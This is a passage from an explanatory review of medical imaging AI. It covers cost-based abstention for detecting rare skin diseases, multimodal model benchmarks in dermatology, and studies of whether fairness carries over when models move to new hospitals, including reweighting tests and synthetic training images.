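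### When abstaining is worth it

A detector that abstains more often catches more outliers but helps fewer patients with common conditions. To weigh these effects against each other, Guha Roy and colleagues assigned a penalty to each kind of mistake. A wrong diagnosis has a penalty of 1, whether the patient has a different common condition or a rare one. Abstaining when the patient has a common condition has a penalty of 0.5. Correct diagnoses and abstentions on outliers have no penalty. The researchers say the penalties are meant to approximate the effect on users' trust, and they call the numbers simplifications.

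These costs imply a rule for when to abstain, provided that the model's probabilities are accurate. Let p_top be the probability of the most likely inlier condition. If the model diagnoses that condition, it is wrong with probability 1 − p_top, so the expected cost is 1 − p_top. If it abstains, it pays 0.5 whenever the patient has a common condition, so the expected cost is 0.5 × (1 − p(out)). Diagnosing is cheaper only if

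1 − p_top < (1 − p(out)) / 2

which rearranges to

p_top > (1 + p(out)) / 2

In the invented case above, p_top is 0.30, but it would have to exceed 0.725 for diagnosing to be better than abstaining. The expected loss is 0.70 for diagnosing and 0.275 for abstaining. Since p_top can't be more than 1 − p(out), abstaining is always better once p(out) is above one third.

The team's system instead abstains when p(out) alone is above a threshold. This can go wrong when the disease is probably on the list but no single diagnosis is clearly the most likely. Suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for eczema, 0.35 for psoriasis and 0.20 for acne, and p(out) is 0.05. Because p(out) is so low, the system would probably diagnose eczema, at an expected cost of 0.60, while the expected cost of abstaining would be 0.475.

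In their 2024 survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues draw the same distinction. They use "selective classification" for declining to answer when confidence is too low on familiar kinds of data, and treat OOD detection as a separate task. A method can be good at one and worse at the other. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) tested this on fetal ultrasound images. Networks trained to recognise the scanner were better at detecting images with altered characteristics than networks trained to recognise the view of the fetus. But the scanner networks' uncertainty was generally a worse guide to when to abstain from classifying the view. The researchers had expected the better outlier detectors to do well at both.

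In Roy and colleagues' cost analysis, their method had a lower cost than the reject class at every threshold, and its cost was lowest when it caught 92% of outliers. At that setting, it would probably also refuse many inliers, about 52% if the scores for inliers and outliers follow bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 83.0%. That assumption is crude, but it predicts a false positive rate of 61.6% when 95% of outliers are caught, close to the reported 61.4%.

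Abstaining would also carry a higher average penalty in practice than on the test set, because outliers make up 44% of the test cases but only about 20% of the cases in the service. A system that refused every case would incur an average penalty of 0.28 per patient on the test set and 0.40 in the service. The proportion of outliers doesn't affect AUROC, but it does affect the best threshold, and with the best threshold for the service, the system would probably abstain less often. The training set had 11% outliers, so p(out) may also need adjusting before anyone can treat it as a true probability.

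The study assigns the same penalty to mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole as to confusing two mild rashes. It assigns no penalty to a correct abstention, even though a clinician then has to see the patient. No clinician or patient used the system in the study, so nobody knows how its mistakes or abstentions would affect their trust or decisions.

### Later work and multimodal models

Later detectors haven't clearly solved the problem, though their results aren't directly comparable because the studies use different images. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a method that combines images with text. It reached an AUROC of about 86% on the ISIC-4 skin collection but only 73% on Skin40. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* reports a test in which a classifier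 trained on four categories of skin lesion was shown photographs of other diagnoses. A standard outlier score had an AUROC of 59.9%, not far above chance.

Anudeep and Sundaresan train several prediction heads, each suited to common or rarer classes, along with a separate outlier detector that learns from everyday photographs. On skin lesions, they report a 13% reduction in the average false positive rate compared with other methods. They left the HOD loss out of the comparison because they consider newer methods better at handling rare classes. They also object that it reduces OOD detection to recognising new classes and leaves out problems such as blurred images or a different type of camera. That description is fair, but Roy and colleagues set out to detect new diseases. Anudeep and Sundaresan's average also includes some much easier outliers, such as photographs of everyday objects, so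 it doesn't show which method would do better on rare rashes.

Multimodal models, which take in both images and text, are not limited to a fixed list of diagnoses, so they can name a rare disease if they recognise it. But they still need to detect cases they can't diagnose reliably. In *Mind the Rarities*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,354 difficult cases from published case reports to test how well such models reason about rare skin conditions.

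In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five models on hospital consultations. Given only the images, GPT-4.1 included the right diagnosis in its top three in 24.65% of cases, compared with 32% to 49% on three public collections. The team also tested whether the models could identify severe cases, which is close to what an abstaining system does when it decides who needs a clinician. From images alone, every model missed more than half of the severe cases. With notes from the referring clinician, the best model caught roughly 65% to 72%. GPT-4.1 is well behind the current generation, so these figures are weak evidence of what the best models can now do.

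The most direct test of abstention used three other models, two of them newer than GPT-4.1. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) gave 78 cases to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview and asked for up to three diagnoses, each with a confidence rating from one to five. On images alone, Gemini's top choice matched the joint first choice of two dermatologists in 29.1% of comparisons. A third dermatologist's top choice matched that joint choice in 28.6%, so the cases were difficult even for specialists.

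The confidence ratings were much less useful than the diagnoses. The models were consistently overconfident, and their ratings had almost no relation to how difficult a case was. Dolphin and Knowles conclude that using the ratings to decide which cases to pass to a clinician would be unsafe. They deliberately chose cheaper models and tested only one way of asking for confidence. They also cite earlier evidence that the probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers can be reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. A hospital with access to those probabilities might therefore get a better signal from them than from the model's stated confidence.

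## Checking whether a fair model stays fair at a new site

A new clinic can cause problems even if it sees only diseases that the model knows. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a skin model on adult cases from a teledermatology service in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. Karthikesalingam is fourteenth of the paper's 17 authors. The model takes in photographs and the patient's age and sex, and chooses between 26 common conditions and "other". The team counted it as correct if the right condition was among its top three. These are averages over ten copies with different random seeds:

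| Age | US | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Largest gap (points) | 1.05 | 12.86 | 21.3 |

On the US test set, the age groups differed by at most 1.05 percentage points, so a developer could reasonably have called the model fair. The largest gap was 12.86 points in Colombia and 21.3 points at skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand (21,661 cases).

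The Colombian age gap covers only the 1,299 adults. The other 544 patients were children, and the model did better on them (85.3%) than on any adult group, even though it was trained only on adults. So its poor results for older Colombians can't simply be due to a lack of similar patients in training. The gap between men and women stayed at about one point, which shows that a model can lose fairness for one attribute but not another.

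### What can change between sites

Schrouff and colleagues begin with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. In their graph for skin conditions, age and sex affect which condition a person has, and all three affect the photograph. They then add the site to the graph and ask which variables it affects directly.

A demographic shift occurs when, for example, the new site has older patients. A label shift occurs when patients of the same age and sex have different conditions there, or clinicians label the conditions differently. In a covariate shift, the photographs differ even among patients of the same age, sex and condition, perhaps because the clinic uses another camera. The team calls any combination of these a compound shift. For example, a new imaging device might produce different pictures and also reach a different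 group of patients.

Whether a model stays fair at a new site depends on the fairness measure as well as the shift in the data. Suppose a model catches 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, among both younger and older patients. At the first hospital, 10% of each age group has the disease, so accuracy is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 90% = 89% for both. At the second, the rate is still 10% among younger patients but 50% among older ones, so accuracy for older patients is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 90% = 85%. The model is now four percentage points less accurate for older patients than for younger ones, but its true and false positive rates are still the same for both groups, so it still satisfies equalized odds.

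The equalized-odds gap stays the same at a new site if, among patients with the same attributes and label, the model's inputs have the same distribution at both sites. For skin photographs, this condition can still hold when the age mix changes or a disease is more or less common, but not when the new site uses a different camera.

The table shows gaps in accuracy, which differences in disease rates could partly explain. But the pattern also changed within single conditions, where disease rates have no influence. For seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, accuracy differed between age groups by 4.0 points in the US and by 31.8 points in Australia and New Zealand, where the model did better on older patients, the reverse of its overall pattern. Some of these subgroups are small, but a gap that large is hard to explain by chance alone.

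### How the test works

It isn't enough to compare the two sites variable by variable, because a change in one variable also affects the variables it causes. An older population will have more age-related disease even if nothing else is different. The team therefore reweights the patients so that the causes of a variable match across sites, and then checks whether the variable itself still differs. A patient whose causes have the value *v* at site *s* gets a weight of

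w_s(v) ∝ 1 / P(v | s)

so that patients of a kind that is rare at a site count for more.

Suppose 20% of patients at one clinic and 60% at another are older, and at both clinics a condition affects 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. The overall rate is 8% at the first clinic and 14% at the second. The weights make each age group count for half at both clinics, so the weighted rate is 12.5% at each. The whole difference came from age, so there is a demographic shift but no label shift. A difference that remained after weighting would be evidence of a label shift.

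With real data, the team estimates the weights by training a classifier to guess the site from the causes. They then use a t-test, repeated on resampled data, to compare the weighted averages. Photographs contain too many numbers to compare directly, so they compare the outputs of a trained skin model. When they split the US data at random and compared the parts, the test raised a false alarm about 2% to 8.5% of the time, around the intended 5%. When they removed cases so that the acne patients were about ten years older on average, the test correctly flagged age and diagnosis but not the images.

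They found all three kinds of shift in Colombia. The median age was 44 rather than 40, three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency after adjustment for age and sex, and the images differed. They also found all three kinds of shift in Australia and New Zealand, where 25 categories differed, though part of the increase may be due to the larger sample. The tests show what changed, but not how much each change contributed to the 12.86-point gap.

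Training on more varied data did not close the age gap. The team added the Australian and New Zealand cases to the US ones, roughly doubling the training set, and the new model still had an age gap of 11.4 points when tested in Colombia.

### A correction that made things worse

The paper's second case uses intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. The model used the first 24 hours of data to predict whether a patient would stay more than three days. The team trained it on 17,641 patients from general medical, surgical and trauma units and applied it to 10,442 patients from two cardiac units.

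The age groups ranked differently by accuracy in the general and cardiac units, although the summary figures made fairness seem to carry over. Accuracy was 78.6% in the general units and 79.7% in the cardiac ones, and the largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both. But the model was clearly less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for younger adults in the general units, and about equally accurate for the two groups in the cardiac ones.

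The team then adjusted the finished model's predictions to equalize the odds across age groups in the general units. There the equalized-odds gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell almost to zero, and the accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8. But in the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. The adjustment compensates for the model's errors in the general units, so it can overcorrect where the errors differ.

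The tests showed that patients' demographics, earlier illnesses and treatments differed between the types of unit. They found no direct effect of unit type on laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay, but these tests were weak. A classifier could tell the types of unit apart with 87.2% accuracy from the variables the team wanted to balance, so there were few comparable patients and the weights were unreliable. The records given to the model also left out the reason for admission, which affects nearly everything else.

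The test needs a large enough sample, and its results depend on a graph that the researchers have to assume. It can't adjust for unrecorded causes, and because it compares averages, it can miss other changes. Schrouff and colleagues therefore say it should be used to point out potential problems, not to certify stability. Testing for label and covariate shifts also requires diagnoses from the new site. A developer who has those diagnoses can measure the fairness gap directly, so the test is mainly useful for explaining the gap.

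Most of the team's recommendations concern data, choice of task and monitoring rather than better algorithms. The team suggests collecting data early from the places where the model will be used, and choosing tasks where unfairness would do less harm or where clinical safeguards exist. For example, a model could outline a lesion instead of diagnosing it. The team also recommends running a model at a new site without letting it influence care, retraining it on local data if necessary, and monitoring its fairness after launch.

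### Adding synthetic patients

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues tried to fill gaps in the training data with artificial images. Karthikesalingam is the eleventh of 12 authors, and the contribution statement in the 2023 preprint credits him with helping to formulate the problem in its clinical setting, interpret the results and revise the text.

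They first train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a realistic image by removing the noise in many small steps. It can learn to produce a requested condition in a patient of a requested sex. They then generate images evenly across the groups but keep each condition as common as it was in the real data. If 2% of the real cases are melanoma, 2% of the synthetic ones are too, but half of those show men and half show women. Finally, they train the classifier on a mixture, so that it minimises

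L = α L_real + (1 − α) L_synthetic

where α is the share of real images. They chose α by testing different values on validation data. The best share of synthetic images was 50% for slides of lymph-node tissue, 75% for skin and 100% for chest X-rays.

| Images | Unseen site | Main reported changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue | Another hospital | Accuracy up 48.5% |
| Chest X-rays | National Institutes of Health | Average AUROC up 5.2%, gap between sexes down 44.6% |
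| Skin | Australian clinics | Sensitivity for high-risk conditions up 63.5%, gap between sexes 7.5 times smaller |

These are relative changes, and they depend heavily on the baseline. The tissue figure is the improvement over a model trained on unaltered images. The improvement was only 3.2% over a model trained with a much simpler technique, randomly altering the images' colours. The preprint gives the improvement over the model trained on unaltered images as 7.7 percentage points. That and the tissue figure can't both be right for the same comparison, because that model's accuracy would then have been about 16% on a yes-or-no task where guessing gets 50%.

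The skin result comes from a deliberately extreme test. The team removed most of the men from the US training data, leaving 115 men and 8,972 women, then tested the models on Australian images in which men were a slight majority. The baseline was a standard network first trained on general photographs. Ktena and colleagues show the underlying rates only on a graph, so the absolute benefit isn't obvious from the headline figures. A 63.5% rise could take sensitivity from 20% to 33% or from 40% to 65%, and a gap 7.5 times smaller could mean a fall from 15 points to 2 or from 3 points to 0.4. The preprint also counts urticaria (hives) as a high-risk condition and the journal version doesn't, yet the results are identical in both, so one of the descriptions may be wrong.

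The diffusion model had also trained on unlabelled images from the Australian clinics, which the baseline hadn't seen, and some of the improvement may have come from that. The X-ray experiment is a cleaner test because neither model had seen any images from the target site. Its gains were smaller but still substantial. They can't have come from balancing the sexes, because the team specified only the diagnosis when generating X-rays.

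Three dermatologists judged about half of the synthetic skin images good enough to diagnose. When they made a diagnosis, their first choice matched the intended condition 56% of the time. Dermatologists looking at real photographs of the same conditions agreed with their colleagues' combined diagnosis 54% of the time. The usable images therefore seem about as recognisable as real ones.

But if none of the 115 men in a generator's training data had a particular rare cancer, the generator has no examples of how that cancer looks in men. It may produce inaccurate images, or the same image repeatedly, and the classifier will then learn to make confident mistakes. The generator can also reproduce faulty labels and the effects of unequal access to care. Ktena and colleagues warn about most of these problems and say that synthetic images should supplement the collection of real data, not replace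 it.

The theory behind the method also has a gap, because it assumes that images of a given condition in a given group look the same in the training data as in the fair population the team is aiming for. This allows for shifts in demographics and disease rates but not for covariate shifts, which Schrouff and colleagues found at both of their new skin sites. The experiments suggest that the method can help anyway, but there is no guarantee that it will.

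### Choosing a model for a hospital it hasn't seen

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues ran a much broader test and got less encouraging results. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using six training methods, and tested them on collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. They did not try synthetic images.

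Several methods for correcting unfairness worked well on the Boston data. With ordinary training, the share of cardiomegaly cases the model missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Two of the methods closed that gap with little change in AUROC. But fairer models also tended to have larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched actual disease rates.

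The improvements often failed to carry over. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston reliably had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but the relationship for fairness varied by finding and attribute. For effusion and age, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax (air around the lung) and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at other hospitals. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

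Yang and colleagues split the gap at a new site into the old gap and the difference in how the move affected each group:

new gap = old gap + (change for group 1 − change for group 2)

In one case, they moved a model that identifies healthy X-rays from California to Boston. The share of ill patients it wrongly declared healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap between them grew from almost nothing to 3.2 points. Correcting the original gap in California would have made hardly any difference in Boston.

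Developers often have to choose a model before they have data from the next hospital. The team compared several ways of choosing across 42 combinations of dataset, finding and attribute. On average, the models whose features revealed least about the attribute had smaller fairness gaps at new sites than the models that were fairest in Boston. The best training method removes demographic information from the features, much as gradient reversal does in ShorT. *Drop the shortcuts* similarly reports that altering the images improved fairness and made demographics harder for AI to detect.

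Yang and colleagues compared models trained on the same data for the same task and found that stronger encoding went with larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations they highlight. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Brown and colleagues' finding that encoding alone doesn't reveal a shortcut, which was based on models trained on different data. Both groups note that a model may not use everything it encodes.

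The two results are therefore compatible. Weak encoding limits how much a model can rely on an attribute, so it is a sensible precaution when nobody knows what the next hospital will be like. It could backfire for some findings, though, as the "abnormal" models in the ShorT study suggest. Yang and colleagues also varied the training methods and settings, which could have changed encoding and fairness separately, so their correlations are weaker evidence of cause than ShorT's.

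A hospital with its own data doesn't need to rely on such a rule. In an MIT article, Zhang advised hospitals to "thoroughly evaluate any external models on your own data" and to train their own models if they have enough data.

*Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (Rehman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) continues the work with synthetic images. It reports that for one of its models trained on synthetic X-rays, AUROC differed by 1.4 points between racial groups and 1.7 between age groups. For models trained on real datasets, the differences were 3.0 to 7.5 points for race and 1.1 to 3.6 for age. The synthetic-data model therefore had a smaller racial gap than any of the real-data models, but the best real-data model had a smaller age gap. A small gap in one dataset may not last at another hospital, as happened with the Boston models.

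Few developers seem to check whether a fair model stays fair at a new site. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a 2026 review of models that combine several kinds of medical data, found that most studies report only aggregate performance, without results for subgroups. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another 2026 review, testing at several outside sites is still uncommon.
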